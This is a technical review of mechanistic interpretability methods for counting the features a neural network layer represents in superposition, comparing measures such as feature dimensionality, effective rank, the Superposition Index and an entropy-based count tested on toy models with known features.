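# Testing measures of feature count on models whose true features are known

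## Features, superposition and why known answers are needed

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how the parts of a trained neural network produce its behavior. A network passes its input through a series of layers made up of neurons. Each neuron outputs one number, its activation, so for any input, the state of a layer with N neurons is a list of N numbers, or a point in an N-dimensional space. Researchers want to translate this list into features, which are properties of the input that the network represents, such as a text being in French or a patch of an image containing a left-facing curve.

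If each neuron stood for one feature, counting a layer's neurons would show how many features it represents. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) found in *Toy Models of Superposition* that some neurons do correspond to single features, but that this seems to be rare in large language models. A neuron in these models often responds to several unrelated things, and researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. Most researchers therefore look for directions instead, on the hypothesis that the network represents a feature by moving the layer's activations along a fixed direction, and moves them further when the feature is stronger. This hypothesis doesn't fit everything. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) cite representations of days and months that lie on a circle in a plane, which no single direction captures.

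If features are directions, a layer with N neurons can represent more than N features. Only N directions can be perpendicular to one another in N dimensions, but the number that can be nearly perpendicular grows exponentially with N. Superposition is when a layer represents more features than it has neurons, using directions that overlap.

An example with five features in two neurons shows the effect of the overlap. Suppose the five directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon, each one unit long and 72° from its neighbours. A feature's reading is how far the layer's activation extends along that feature's direction. If only the first feature is present, at strength 1, its reading is 1. Its two neighbours have readings of 0.31, the cosine of 72°, and the two features on the far side have readings of −0.81, although all four are absent. These false readings are called interference.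 Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and then setting negative results to zero removes them, but also reduces the true reading to 0.69.

When the first and third features are present together, the second, which lies between them, reads 0.62, while the two that are present read 0.19 each. The strongest signal therefore belongs to a feature that is absent. Spacing the directions differently would not avoid this kind of interference. Shi and colleagues calculate that the squared overlaps in the pentagon add up to 7.5, the minimum for five unit directions in a plane. The scheme works only if features rarely occur together, that is, if they are sparse.

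Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. If two features each have their own neuron and both feature directions are rotated by 45°, both neurons respond to both features, but the directions are still at right angles and the features do not interfere. The number of readable features can also depend on the method used to read them. Shi and colleagues consider two features that share one neuron, the first pushing it up and the second pushing it down, each present with probability p. A reader that sets negative values to zero explains a fraction 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, about 95 per cent when p is 0.05. The best purely linear reader explains half, however rare the features are. Under a strict standard of readability, the neuron therefore has two readable features with the first reader and none with the linear one.

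These difficulties would be manageable if someone could check a count against a list of the network's features. No such list exists for a language model, and Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, says this is why the field relies on proxy scores. The definition of a feature isn't settled either. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions and used the third, a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron to, though they admitted that it is slightly circular.

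One early estimate of feature count had no known answer to check it against. *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, published by the AI safety company Conjecture in December 2022, described "very weak, tentative evidence" that a small language model with 256-entry activation vectors held over 100,000 features. One of the researchers later regretted giving a figure at all, because many readers had made too much of it despite the caveats.

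### The toy model

Without a list of a network's true features, researchers can instead study a network whose features were chosen in advance. Elhage and colleagues, at Anthropic and Harvard, built the network that most later work copies. They imagined a large network in which every feature has its own neuron, and tested whether a narrower layer could store that network's activations and reconstruct them.

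The input is a vector f of M numbers, one for each feature. Each number is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value spread evenly between 0 and 1. There is no text or image behind it. Feature 7 is the seventh entry and nothing more. In the notation of Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, the network then has two steps:

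x = Wf

f′ = ReLU(Wᵀx + b)

The matrix W has N rows and M columns, with N smaller than M, so the first step squeezes M features into a bottleneck of N neurons whose activations are x. Column i of W, written wᵢ, is the direction that feature i receives in the bottleneck. The second step reads every feature back along its own direction, adds a bias b (one number per feature), and applies ReLU, which turns negative values into zero. It is the same reading rule as in the pentagon. Training adjusts W and b to make the following loss small on average over many random inputs:

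L = Σᵢ ωᵢ (fᵢ − f′ᵢ)²

Here ωᵢ is the importance of feature i, which the experimenter sets. In one of the original experiments, with 20 features and 5 neurons, importance falls off as 0.7ⁱ, which biases training towards the more important features.

After training, the experimenter can use the matrix WᵀW to check which features the network represents and how much they interfere. The matrix has a row and a column for each feature. Its diagonal entries are the squared lengths of the feature directions, which are close to 1 for features the network represents and close to 0 for features it has dropped. Each off-diagonal entry is the overlap between two features, which directly measures their interference.

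To see why superposition appears at all, Elhage and colleagues first took the ReLU away. The loss then behaves roughly like this:

L ~ Σᵢ ωᵢ (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ ωⱼ (wⱼ·wᵢ)²

The first sum shrinks as the network represents more features, and the second grows as they overlap. In the linear network, once every dimension is in use, representing another feature always adds more to the second sum than it removes from the first, so the network never represents more than N features. With ReLU, when only one feature is active, negative overlaps cause no error and a negative bias can cancel small positive ones. The remaining error comes from several features being active at once, which becomes rare as S approaches 1.

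The results match this account. With five features, two neurons and dense inputs, the trained network gives the two most important features a dimension each and drops the other three. At S = 0.8 it represents four features in two pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At S = 0.9 it represents all five, arranged in a pentagon.

The known answer is the number of features the model represents, which can be smaller than M, the number the experimenter supplies, and has to be worked out from the trained weights. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained a toy model with 32 features, 8 neurons and a sparsity of 0.95, and found that it represented 22 features well and dropped the 10 least important. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) treats all features as equally important and still describes a partial phase, in which directions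 overlap and some features are missing.

Those weights can also mislead if training stops early. Bal ran a control with 20 features and 20 neurons, so every feature could have its own dimension. At a sparsity of 0.99, about 82 per cent of the features looked superposed after 1,500 training steps, but none did after 8,000. Very sparse features appear in few training batches, so the network learns them slowly and can look superposed before it has finished training.

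### Sparse autoencoders

In a language model, we can observe the activations x, but not the feature vector f or the matrix W that maps features to neurons. The usual tool for inferring features from x is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). The Conjecture researchers had tried it on artificial activations built from known directions and found, somewhat to their surprise, that it recovered those directions. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) then applied SAEs to language models in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*.

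An SAE is itself a small network, with an encoder and a decoder:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x′ = W_dec z = Σᵢ zᵢ dᵢ

The encoder turns the N activations into D numbers, most of them zero. The decoder rebuilds the activations by adding up directions dᵢ, each scaled by its number zᵢ. The D directions form the dictionary, and its entries are called latents. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, prefer this word to "features" because it distinguishes what the SAE has learned from what the language model is supposed to contain. Whether a latent corresponds to a feature has to be tested.

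Rebuilding x accurately is not hard with a large dictionary. The difficulty is to do it with few latents at a time, and there are two common ways of forcing this. The older one adds a penalty to the loss:

L = ‖x − x′‖² + λ Σᵢ |zᵢ|

The second term is the L1 penalty, the total activation of the latents multiplied by a coefficient λ. A larger λ penalizes activation more, so training settles on fewer and weaker latents. The weakening is an unwanted side effect. A commenter on the Conjecture report illustrated it with a one-latent SAE that has to reproduce the number 2. Its loss is the squared error plus the size of its guess, which is lowest when it guesses 1.5 instead of 2.

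The newer method, TopK, drops the penalty and with it the pressure to shrink active latents. The encoder keeps the k largest values on each input and sets the rest to zero, so the experimenter chooses the number of active latents directly. To measure the difference on toy-model activations, Bal kept the same latents active and refitted their strengths. The strengths rose by 22.5 per cent in the L1 autoencoder but hardly changed in the TopK one. This matters for any measure calculated from latent strengths, including the entropy-based count of Bereska and colleagues.

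The experimenter picks the dictionary size, D, before training, usually as a multiple of N, so D is not a count of the model's features. Lieberum and colleagues released more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, with over 30 million latents in total, and said that many probably overlap. Leaving out latents that never fire helps only a little, because a live latent may still be a fragment of a feature or a blend of several. Shi and colleagues mention a dictionary for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet with 34 million latents, of which roughly 12 million were live, and they caution that such widths describe the fitted dictionary.

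### Comparing a measure with the known answer

A measure of feature count therefore needs to be tested on a case where the experimenter already knows the features. One option is to train a toy model and read its weights. Another is to generate artificial activations directly, without a network. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) does this by fixing a set of directions, drawing at random which ones are active and how strongly, and adding them up. Training can't drop a feature from data made this way, so the experimenter knows exactly which features went into each activation.

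The next step is to apply the measure as it would be used in practice. The experimenter trains an SAE on the activations alone and computes the measure from its output, without using the true directions at either step. The experimenter then compares the result with the reference value calculated from the known model. Bereska and colleagues followed these steps with 100 toy models.

When many models are tested, the comparison usually uses a correlation coefficient. Pearson's r is the covariance of two sets of numbers divided by the product of their standard deviations, and ranges from −1 to 1. It equals 1 when the paired values lie exactly on a rising straight line, whatever its slope or intercept. Spearman's ρ is the same calculation on ranks instead of values. It equals 1 when a higher value in one set always goes with a higher value in the other, even if the relation is strongly curved.

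Neither r nor ρ measures whether the counts are correct. If three models represent 5, 10 and 20 features and a measure returns 10, 20 and 40, both coefficients are exactly 1 even though every count is double the true number.

A measure that ranks models correctly but gets the scale wrong is good enough for some purposes, such as finding out whether a change in training makes a network represent more features or fewer. But a measure with small errors can still rank models wrongly. If the true counts are 9, 10 and 11 and the measure returns 11, 10 and 9, no count is off by more than two, but the ranking is reversed.

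A correct feature count does not show that the procedure found the right features. An SAE could describe a layer of 20 features with 20 latents that each point halfway between two true directions, so the count would be correct even though every latent was wrong. To test for this, the experimenter has to match latents to ground-truth features one by one. Chanin scores each match both by direction and by whether the latent fires on the inputs where the feature is active.

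A latent can lie along a feature's direction and still not fire when the feature is present. Bal took 22 features that each had a closely aligned latent, with an absolute cosine of at least 0.90. In a poorly trained SAE, 17 of those latents never fired when their feature was present. In a well-trained one, 2 of the 22 still failed to fire because of the toy model's own geometry. When two features point in opposite directions, a single latent lies along the line of both, but it can fire for only one of them.

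## Measures of feature count and what each one counts

Researchers have several formulas for the number of features in a layer, and the formulas disagree even when every feature is known. For the pentagon, which has five features in two neurons, the formulas below give 5 (the number of features), 2.5 (the number of features per neuron) or 2 (the number of dimensions the features occupy). Some formulas need the true weights of a toy model, and others need only a layer's activations or the latents of an SAE.

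### Measures that need the true weights

Since the squared lengths of the feature directions are near 1 for represented features and near 0 for dropped ones, their sum is a rough count of the features a toy model represents. Elhage and colleagues divided the number of neurons by this sum to get "dimensions per feature", and used it for models whose features are all equally important. Bereska and colleagues turned the ratio upside down to get features per neuron:

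ψ_Frob = Σᵢ ‖wᵢ‖² / N

The sum is the squared Frobenius norm of W, meaning the total of its squared entries. For the pentagon, ψ_Frob is 5/2.

This measure depends on the scale of the weights. Doubling every weight quadruples it, although the number of features and the angles between them stay the same. Training a toy model keeps the lengths near 1, but sometimes only roughly. Bal trained models with 160 features and 20 neurons at a sparsity of 0.99, and the squared lengths averaged about 1.40. The sum is then about 224, which gives about 11.2 features per neuron, although the true ratio is 8.

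Elhage and colleagues also defined a score for each feature, called feature dimensionality:

Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (ŵᵢ·wⱼ)²

Here ŵᵢ is wᵢ rescaled to length 1, and the sum runs over all features, including feature i itself. (Dᵢ is unrelated to the dictionary size D.) The numerator is large if the network represents the feature strongly, and the denominator is large if other features also extend along its direction. A feature with a dimension to itself scores 1, each member of an opposite pair scores 1/2, and each corner of the pentagon scores 2/5.

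The sum of the scores Dᵢ counts the dimensions in use, not the features. Shi and colleagues cite a proof by Scherlis and colleagues that this sum never exceeds the rank of W, which is at most N. The five scores in the pentagon add up to 2, and so do the scores of two features that each have their own neuron.

A low score is also ambiguous, because a feature can score near zero if the network has dropped it or if it shares its direction with many others. Bal went further and gave an example in which a vanishing feature scores 1. Two features have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a third has the direction (0.000001, 0.000001), so the network has all but dropped it. But Bal's formula differs from the original, because it has wᵢ in the denominator instead of the unit vector ŵᵢ:

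‖wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²

For the third feature, the numerator of this version is 2 × 10⁻¹² and the denominator is almost exactly the same, so the score is 1. With the unit vector restored, the denominator is about 1 and the score is about 2 × 10⁻¹², which correctly marks the feature as dropped. The original formula has the same flaw only for a direction perpendicular to all the others, which scores 1 however short it is.

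The change of formula also affects one of Bal's findings. In the models with 160 features, every feature scored about 0.08. Bal treated a score below 0.1 as a sign that a feature might be missing, but the squared lengths showed that none was. Bal therefore described a separate regime of "diffuse sharing", in which each feature overlaps slightly with very many others. Bal's score is the original score divided by ‖wᵢ‖². Multiplying 0.08 by the squared length of 1.40 gives about 0.11, which is above the cut-off and not far below 0.125, the highest average that 160 features can reach in 20 dimensions. These features would have counted as ordinary superposed ones under the original formula. Bal's advice to check ‖wᵢ‖² alongside Dᵢ is still sound, because a cut-off on Dᵢ alone will misclassify features whenever enough of them share the space.

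Feature dimensionality is harder to use outside toy models because nobody knows which feature a column of weights should stand for. In *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, Göring, London and colleagues (2025) tried it on ordinary networks, although they noted that there is no canonical way to do this. They trained one network on true labels and another on shuffled labels, with 20,000 examples each. In the final layer of the shuffled-label network, most scores were near zero and a few were higher, the pattern they expected from a network that had learned a few important features, but its test loss was 6.4. The true-label network had a test loss of 2 × 10⁻⁷, but its scores were spread out. The scores also shifted when the researchers rescaled the networks' outputs.

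None of these formulas checks whether a feature's value can be read back. Shi and colleagues propose a measure that does, the packing degree:

κ = (largest number of overlapping features that one decoder can read to within a tolerance ε) / N

Packing degree is perhaps the closest measure to what people mean when they ask how many features a layer holds. Computing it requires the true features, how often they occur and a choice of decoder. The definition includes only features that overlap with at least one other, so a layer that gives every feature its own perpendicular direction has a packing degree of 0.

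### Measures based on variance

If the weights W are unknown, we can still measure how the layer's activations vary from input to input. The covariance matrix of N neurons is an N-by-N table, with each neuron's variance on the diagonal and the covariances of pairs elsewhere. Its eigenvalues e₁, …, e_N are the variances along N perpendicular axes, chosen so that the first axis captures as much variance as possible, the next as much as possible of the remainder, and so on. Dividing each eigenvalue by their total gives shares vᵢ, from which researchers compute two measures:

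effective rank = exp(−Σᵢ vᵢ log vᵢ)

participation ratio = 1 / Σᵢ vᵢ²

Both equal 1 if all the variance lies along one axis, and N if it is spread evenly over all N axes. Neither can be larger than N, because the variance is divided among only N eigenvalues.

In the pentagon, if the five features are independent and equally active, the activations vary equally in every direction of the plane. Effective rank and participation ratio are therefore both 2, the same as for two features with one neuron each. These measures are useful for measuring how much of a layer's space is in use, but they cannot detect superposition because they cannot exceed N.

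Bereska and colleagues hoped to use the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix of an SAE's latents to detect latents that always fire together and should count as one. For a dictionary of D latents the matrix is D by D, so it could in principle have far more than N nonzero eigenvalues, and an SAE would appear to avoid this limit. They gave up the idea because they concluded that the matrix has rank at most N, whatever the size of the dictionary.

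Their argument is correct for latents that are linear functions of the activations, but the latents in their own SAEs pass through a ReLU. For example, suppose a neuron's activation is −1, 0 or 1 on different inputs, and one latent fires when it is positive and another when it is negative. The covariance matrix of the two latents has rank 2, even though there is only one neuron. The rank limit therefore does not rule out the method for ReLU latents. It is still unknown whether the eigenvalues would give a good count.

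### The Superposition Index

Pertl, Xuanyuan and Liò (2025), in *Superposition in Graph Neural Networks*, got past the limit by counting features separately and using effective rank only for the dimensions. They studied networks that process graphs, meaning data made of nodes and the links between them. Their measure is:

SI = k / EffRank(C)

Each row of the matrix C is the direction of one concept that the researchers labelled in the data, and k is the number of rows. They found the directions in two ways. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the activations whether the concept is present, and they averaged the activations over all examples of a class. They computed the effective rank from the singular values of C, which measure how far the concept directions together extend along each of a set of perpendicular axes.

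They left out concepts that the network had not learned. A probe had to reach an AUC of at least 0.60, where 0.50 is chance and 1 is perfect. A class average counted only if the network classified at least half of the class's examples correctly and assigned fewer than half to any one other class. These cut-offs affect k directly, and an AUC of 0.60 is lenient.

The index is 1 if the concepts occupy as many axes as there are concepts, and 2.5 for the pentagon. Its denominator is the number of axes the concepts occupy, not the width of the layer, so it can exceed 1 even when the layer is wider than the number of concepts. In one experiment, networks with 16 channels (their equivalent of neurons) had to detect rings of three, four, five and six nodes. Dividing four concepts by 16 channels gives 0.25, which suggests ample room, but Pertl and colleagues found many networks with an index above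 1. In one architecture, 87.8 per cent of the trained networks had at least one pair of ring concepts with nearly parallel directions (absolute cosine above 0.9). If superposition means more features than neurons, these four concepts are not evidence of it, although their directions overlap heavily.

The index does not measure how the directions are arranged within the axes they occupy. Pertl and colleagues point out that six directions in a plane have an effective rank of about 2 both when they form a hexagon and when they fall into two opposite clusters. If each cluster has three directions, 25° apart, the index rises only slightly, from 3.0 for the hexagon to about 3.4 for the clusters, while the average squared cosine between two directions rises from 0.40 to 0.75. To measure this difference, they also report the Welch-normalized overlap, which rescales the average squared cosine so that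 0 is the least overlap possible and 1 is what random directions would have. The hexagon scores 0 and the clusters about 3.5.

A more basic limit is that k counts only concepts on the researchers' list. A network trained on real data may represent many properties that nobody has thought to label.

### The entropy count

Bereska and colleagues wanted a count that could exceed N and did not need labels. Their measure starts with the activations of an SAE's latents over many inputs. For each latent, they add up its activation over all the inputs and divide by the total for all latents:

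pᵢ = Σₛ |zᵢₛ| / Σⱼ Σₛ |zⱼₛ|

Here zᵢₛ is the activation of latent i on input s. The shares pᵢ add up to 1, so they can be treated as a probability distribution with a Shannon entropy H(p). The count of effective features, F, is the exponential of this entropy, and ψ is the count per neuron:

H(p) = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

F = exp(H(p))

ψ = F / N

F equals 1 if a single latent accounts for all the activation, and D if all the latents have equal shares. A latent that never fires has a share of zero and adds nothing to F. F can be larger than N because D can. If an SAE found the five features of the pentagon, with one equally active latent for each, F would be 5 and ψ would be 2.5.

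The shares are only meaningful if the dictionary directions have a fixed scale. In an SAE with a separate encoder and decoder, we could double the length of a latent's decoder direction and halve its activation, which would change pᵢ but not the reconstruction. Bereska and colleagues train SAEs that use the same weights for the encoder and decoder, which prevents this rescaling.

Ecologists have the same problem when they describe how many species live in a forest where most of the trees are of one kind. In 1973 Mark Hill put several of their answers into one family, now called Hill numbers:

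F_q = (Σᵢ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q))

The order q sets how much rare items count. Take four latents with shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1:

- At order 0, every latent with a nonzero share counts fully, so F₀ = 4.
- At order 1, the formula has to be taken as a limit, which is the exponential of the entropy. The entropy is 0.94, so F₁ = 2.56. This is the F of Bereska and colleagues.
- At order 2, the squared shares add up to 0.52, so F₂ = 1/0.52 = 1.92.

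Effective rank and participation ratio are the Hill numbers of orders 1 and 2 for shares of variance along perpendicular axes. F differs from them by using shares of activation among latents, which can outnumber the neurons.

The order makes a large difference in practice. In one layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, Bereska and colleagues found that 21,000 latents fired and that F was 5,600. (The caption of their plot gives 10,000 for what appears to be the same layer.)

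They defend order 1 by saying that only Shannon entropy adds up when independent sets of features are combined, changes smoothly with the shares, and is largest when all shares are equal. Order 1 is a reasonable convention, but the logarithm of F_q has all three properties for every positive q, so these properties do not require it. The standard proofs that single out Shannon's formula use a stronger rule about how entropy behaves when outcomes are divided into groups.

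Another property on their list, that adding a feature always increases the count, is false for F. Suppose that four latents have a total activation of 1 each, so F is 4. A fifth latent then appears with a total activation of 36, and the other four are unchanged. The shares are now 0.9 for the new latent and 0.025 for each of the others, so F falls to 1.59 even though five latents are now active.

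### Whether F is a minimum number of neurons

Bereska and colleagues interpret F as the "minimum neurons needed to encode p without interference", and so treat ψ = 1 as the boundary at which superposition begins. In their example, a network might have 1,000 interpretable features but need only 50 neurons, because most features are rarely active.

They base this on Shannon's source coding theorem. If a source emits one symbol at a time, and symbol i has probability pᵢ, the shortest average code length per symbol that preserves the sequence without loss is the entropy H(p). The exponential of H(p) is the number of equally likely symbols that would need the same average code length. Rare symbols add little to the average length because their long codes are seldom used.

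Converting a number of symbols into a number of neurons depends on how precisely a neuron's activation can be read, and the theorem does not provide this conversion. According to Shi and colleagues, one neuron can carry at most 1 + 2R/δ different messages if its activation can range from −R to R and a reader can distinguish values that are δ apart. For example, a neuron that ranges from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.002 has 1,001 distinguishable values. If exactly one of 1,000 equally common features were present on each input, always at the same strength, F would be 1,000, but this one neuron's activation would be enough to identify which feature was present.

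Features in a network also differ from symbols because several can be present at once, each with its own strength. For zero interference, every feature needs a direction perpendicular to all the others, however rarely it occurs. Suppose one feature is active on every input, with a strength that varies around 1, and 100 others are independent of it and of each other, each active at strength 1 on one input in a thousand. The first feature has a share of 0.91 and the others have 0.0009 each, so F is about 2.1, but a linear encoding needs 101 neurons for a linear decoder to recover all the strengths exactly.

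Shi and colleagues give a general explanation based on matrix rank. Encoding M features in N neurons and reading them back with linear maps amounts to multiplying by a matrix of rank at most N, while perfect recovery requires the identity matrix, whose rank is M. For independent features of equal variance, any linear readout therefore loses at least M − N features' worth of variance. A rare feature adds little to the average error because it is usually absent, but it still needs its own dimension. The number of neurons needed for interference-free encoding is therefore the order-0 count of the true features, and F is never larger than that.

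If the decoder can be nonlinear, F can be too high instead. Shi and colleagues place three features in two neurons, with their directions 120° apart. If only one feature is ever active at a time, a ReLU decoder recovers its strength exactly. If all three can be active together at equal strength, their directions cancel out, and no decoder can distinguish this input from one with no features. With equally active features, F is 3 in both cases, even though the layer loses information only in the second.

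Real networks presumably tolerate some error, so it makes sense to ask how many neurons approximate reading requires. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, studied this for M features of which at most k are active at once. They showed that about k² log M neurons are enough for a linear decoder to read every feature to within a fixed error ε on every such input. Their construction gives each feature a direction that overlaps every other by less than ε/k, so k active features can add up to an error of no more than ε. They also proved that any linear scheme needs at least about (k²/log k) log(M/k) neurons, and that adding a bias and an activation function to the decoder does not help much. A decoder that searches for the sparsest explanation of the activations needs only about k log(M/k) neurons.

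These bounds depend on how many features are active together and on the decoder. If the number of equally active features, M, grows from a thousand to a million, F becomes a thousand times larger, while k² log M only doubles. If the number active at once, k, rises from 10 to 20, F stays the same and k² log M quadruples. Shares of total activation are therefore not enough to calculate a minimum width.

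Bereska and colleagues partly concede the point in their discussion of limitations. They write that F measures "effective representational diversity" rather than a literal number of features, and that it is best used to compare networks under identical SAE settings. They suggest one exception for small algorithmic tasks, where F stayed close to N as they narrowed the network.

This is a better reading of F, but it weakens the interpretation of ψ. If each latent matches a different feature, ψ above 1 shows superposition, because F can't exceed the number of active latents. But superposition can also occur when ψ is below 1. For example, if a layer of 50 neurons represented the 101 features described above, some of the features would have to overlap, yet ψ would be about 0.04. Comparisons also need care, because F can fall when a network drops features or when one feature becomes much stronger.

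### The assumptions behind the entropy count

Bereska and colleagues list four assumptions that their measure makes about the SAE and the network.

**One latent per feature.** This measure counts each latent as one feature. F is too high if the SAE splits one feature among several latents, or if some latents correspond to nothing the network uses. It is too low if one latent stands for several features, or if the SAE misses some features. The measure also requires a definite set of features for the latents to match. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) proved in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that a unique efficient set exists if, among other conditions, every input is an exact sum of a few features and the features occur in sufficiently varied combinations. The true number of features in a language model is unknown.

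**Linearity.** The activation vector should be a sum of feature directions, each scaled by the strength of its feature. This fails when one feature controls whether another has any effect, or when a combination of features has a meaning that the individual features lack. For a property arranged in a circle, such as the day of the week, the SAE needs several latents, and F depends on how many it uses.

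**Magnitude as importance.** A latent with a larger total activation should matter more to the network. It may not, since an SAE can faithfully reconstruct details that later layers ignore. Bereska and colleagues support the assumption with a formula in which a latent's activation is its contribution to the reconstruction divided by the L1 coefficient λ. Setting the derivative of the SAE loss to zero gives a different result. For a direction dᵢ of length 1, the best activation for an active latent is:

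zᵢ = dᵢ·r − λ/2

Here r is the part of the layer's activation that the other latents don't explain. The subtraction is the same one that turned 2 into 1.5 in the one-latent SAE. Because of it, a latent's activation is not proportional to its contribution, and the shares pᵢ depend on λ.

Entropy counts each latent as if it carried independent information. If every latent were duplicated, F would double even though the layer would represent the same features. The eigenvalue method that Bereska and colleagues abandoned was meant to detect such cases.

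## The correlation test on 100 toy models

F is calculated from an SAE's latents, so the quality of the SAE limits its accuracy. Bereska and colleagues tested F on 100 toy models whose weights they could inspect. Each model compresses 20 features into 5 neurons, with feature importance decreasing as 0.7ⁱ, the same set-up as one of the original toy-model experiments. The models differ in their sparsity S, which ranges from 0.001 to 0.999.

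The models span almost the full range of sparsity, S. The average number of features present on an input is 20(1 − S), so it falls from nearly 20 in the densest model to 0.02 in the sparsest. A dense model represents its five most important features in one dimension each and drops the rest, while a very sparse one can represent all 20. Bereska and colleagues therefore expect F to lie between N and M, here 5 and 20, so ψ should lie between 1 and 4.

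The top of that range is hard to reach. An error on the most important feature adds almost 900 times as much to the loss as the same error on the least important one, and at S = 0.999 each feature appears in only one input in a thousand. Bereska and colleagues trained every model to convergence.

### From the weights to the SAE

The test has two stages. In the first, Bereska and colleagues computed reference values from each toy model's weight matrix W, then applied the entropy formula and the Frobenius measure ψ_Frob to the same weights. Across the 100 models, both results correlated with the reference values at r = 0.99 ± 0.01.

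In the second stage, they ignored the toy models' weights and treated each model as a network with unknown features. They recorded the activations of its five neurons on 10,000 inputs and trained an SAE on them with an L1 coefficient λ of 0.1. The SAE had 40 latents, 20 more than the number of features. They computed ψ from the latents' activations and ψ_Frob from the SAE's weights, and compared both with the reference values.

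The entropy count still correlated with the reference values at r = 0.94 ± 0.02. The correlation remained strong across most of the penalties, model sizes and dictionary sizes tested, but not at the extremes. The Frobenius measure, however, was no longer linearly related to the reference values, and it gave values between 0.1 and 0.7 instead of between 1 and 4. Bereska and colleagues attribute this to the L1 penalty, which changes the sizes of the SAE's weights.

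Outperforming ψ_Frob is weak evidence for the entropy count. Elhage and colleagues designed ψ_Frob for toy models with equally important features, and nobody had proposed it for SAE weights. Bereska and colleagues acknowledge the first point and say they used the formula because it was the only weight-based measure available for comparison.

The size of the failure is also odd. These SAEs use the same weights for encoding and decoding, so for a fixed set of active latents, a change in the activations x changes the reconstruction by Σᵢ dᵢdᵢᵀ times that change, where the sum runs over the active latents. In the dense toy models, all five neurons vary on every input. Reconstructing them accurately requires this matrix to be close to the 5-by-5 identity, so the squared lengths of the active latents' vectors dᵢ must add up to about 5. Dividing by five neurons gives a ψ_Frob of at least about 1.

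Values no higher than 0.7 therefore suggest that the SAEs reconstructed the activations poorly, or that the calculation divided the total by something other than N. For example, dividing by the 40 latents would turn 5 to 20 features into values from 0.125 to 0.5. This is only a guess. A reconstruction error for the 100 SAEs would help to settle it and to judge the entropy count, which comes from the same SAEs, but Bereska and colleagues do not report one.

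### What the reference value is

Bereska and colleagues write in their abstract that the measure "strongly correlates with ground truth in toy models", but they give no formula for this ground truth. They describe measuring superposition directly from W and point to the matrix WᵀW, which has 400 entries for each of these models. However, calculating a correlation requires a single number per model.

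If the reference were the Frobenius value, ψ_Frob would correlate with it at exactly 1 in the first stage, because the two would be the same number. The same goes for the entropy of the weights. Since both measures have a reported correlation of 0.99, either the reference is some third quantity or 0.99 is the correlation between the two measures. The second seems more likely, because the paper describes no third quantity.

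The choice of reference matters because the candidates can differ a lot on the same weights. Suppose five columns of W have squared length 1, five have 0.5 and ten have 0.05. The table gives each method's feature count before dividing by N.

| Reference | Features |
|---|---|
| M, the number of features supplied | 20 |
| Columns with squared length above 0.1 | 10 |
| Frobenius value (sum of squared lengths) | 8 |
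| Exponential entropy of the shares of squared length | 12.0 |
| Exponential entropy of the shares of length | 16.5 |

We can rule out M because it is 20 for every model in the test, and a correlation with a constant is undefined. The number of non-negligible columns is the closest to an ordinary count, but it depends on the cut-off. Lowering the cut-off from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the count from 10 to 20. The Frobenius value and the two entropies need no cut-off, but they treat short columns very differently. A column with a squared length of 0.05 adds 0.05 to the Frobenius value, while ten such columns make up a fifth of the total length and so have a large effect on the last entropy in the table.

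All the methods except M agree if every column has length 0 or 1. Training pushes the columns towards those two lengths, which probably explains why the entropy and Frobenius measures correlate so strongly on the toy weights. A correlation of 0.99 between them would mean that the choice of reference has little effect on r, though it could still affect the size of the error.

For an entropy count based on an SAE, the natural target is the last row of the table. Suppose that the SAE is perfect and has one latent for each represented feature. When feature i is present at strength fᵢ, the activation of its latent is fᵢ‖wᵢ‖. Every feature is present with probability 1 − S and has an average strength of 1/2 when present, so the latent's average activation is:

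‖wᵢ‖ (1 − S) / 2

The factor (1 − S)/2 is the same for all features and cancels when we calculate shares. What remains is:

pᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖ / Σⱼ ‖wⱼ‖

With unlimited data, a perfect SAE would therefore give exactly the entropy of the column lengths. Bereska and colleagues do not derive this, but a footnote in their paper discusses the weight magnitude ‖wᵢ‖ as the alternative to using activations.

The cancellation depends on all 20 features being equally common in the test. Suppose instead that the toy model represents all 20 features with columns of length 1, but ten of them occur one-tenth as often as the others. The entropy of the column lengths still gives a count of 20 features, but a perfect SAE would give an F of only 13.6, because the rare features have smaller shares of the total activation. Bereska and colleagues intend F to work this way, but the test on their 100 models can't show whether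 it is a good way to count features of unequal frequency, because the models have no such features.

Another limitation is that every candidate in the table except M uses only the lengths of the columns, whose squares are on the diagonal of WᵀW. These candidates don't use the overlaps between columns, so they don't measure interference. Five columns of length 1 in two neurons count as five features whether they form a pentagon or all point the same way, although in the second case no decoder could tell the features apart. Toy models rarely end up with all columns pointing the same way, because training penalizes it.

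A more independent reference is available, because a toy model has its own decoder. For each feature, the experimenter can compare the true strengths fᵢ with the strengths f′ᵢ that the model reads back. Shi and colleagues use this score for the purpose:

R²ᵢ = 1 − E[(fᵢ − f′ᵢ)²] / Var(fᵢ)

Here E is the average over inputs and Var(fᵢ) is the variance of the feature's strength. A score of 1 means the feature is read perfectly, and 0 is no better than always guessing its average. For example, if a rare feature's column has a squared length of 1/2 and is perpendicular to all the others, the decoder with no bias outputs half the feature's true strength, so R² is about 0.75. This feature counts as half a feature in the Frobenius value. A count of readable features would include it at an R² threshold of 0.7 but not at 0.9.

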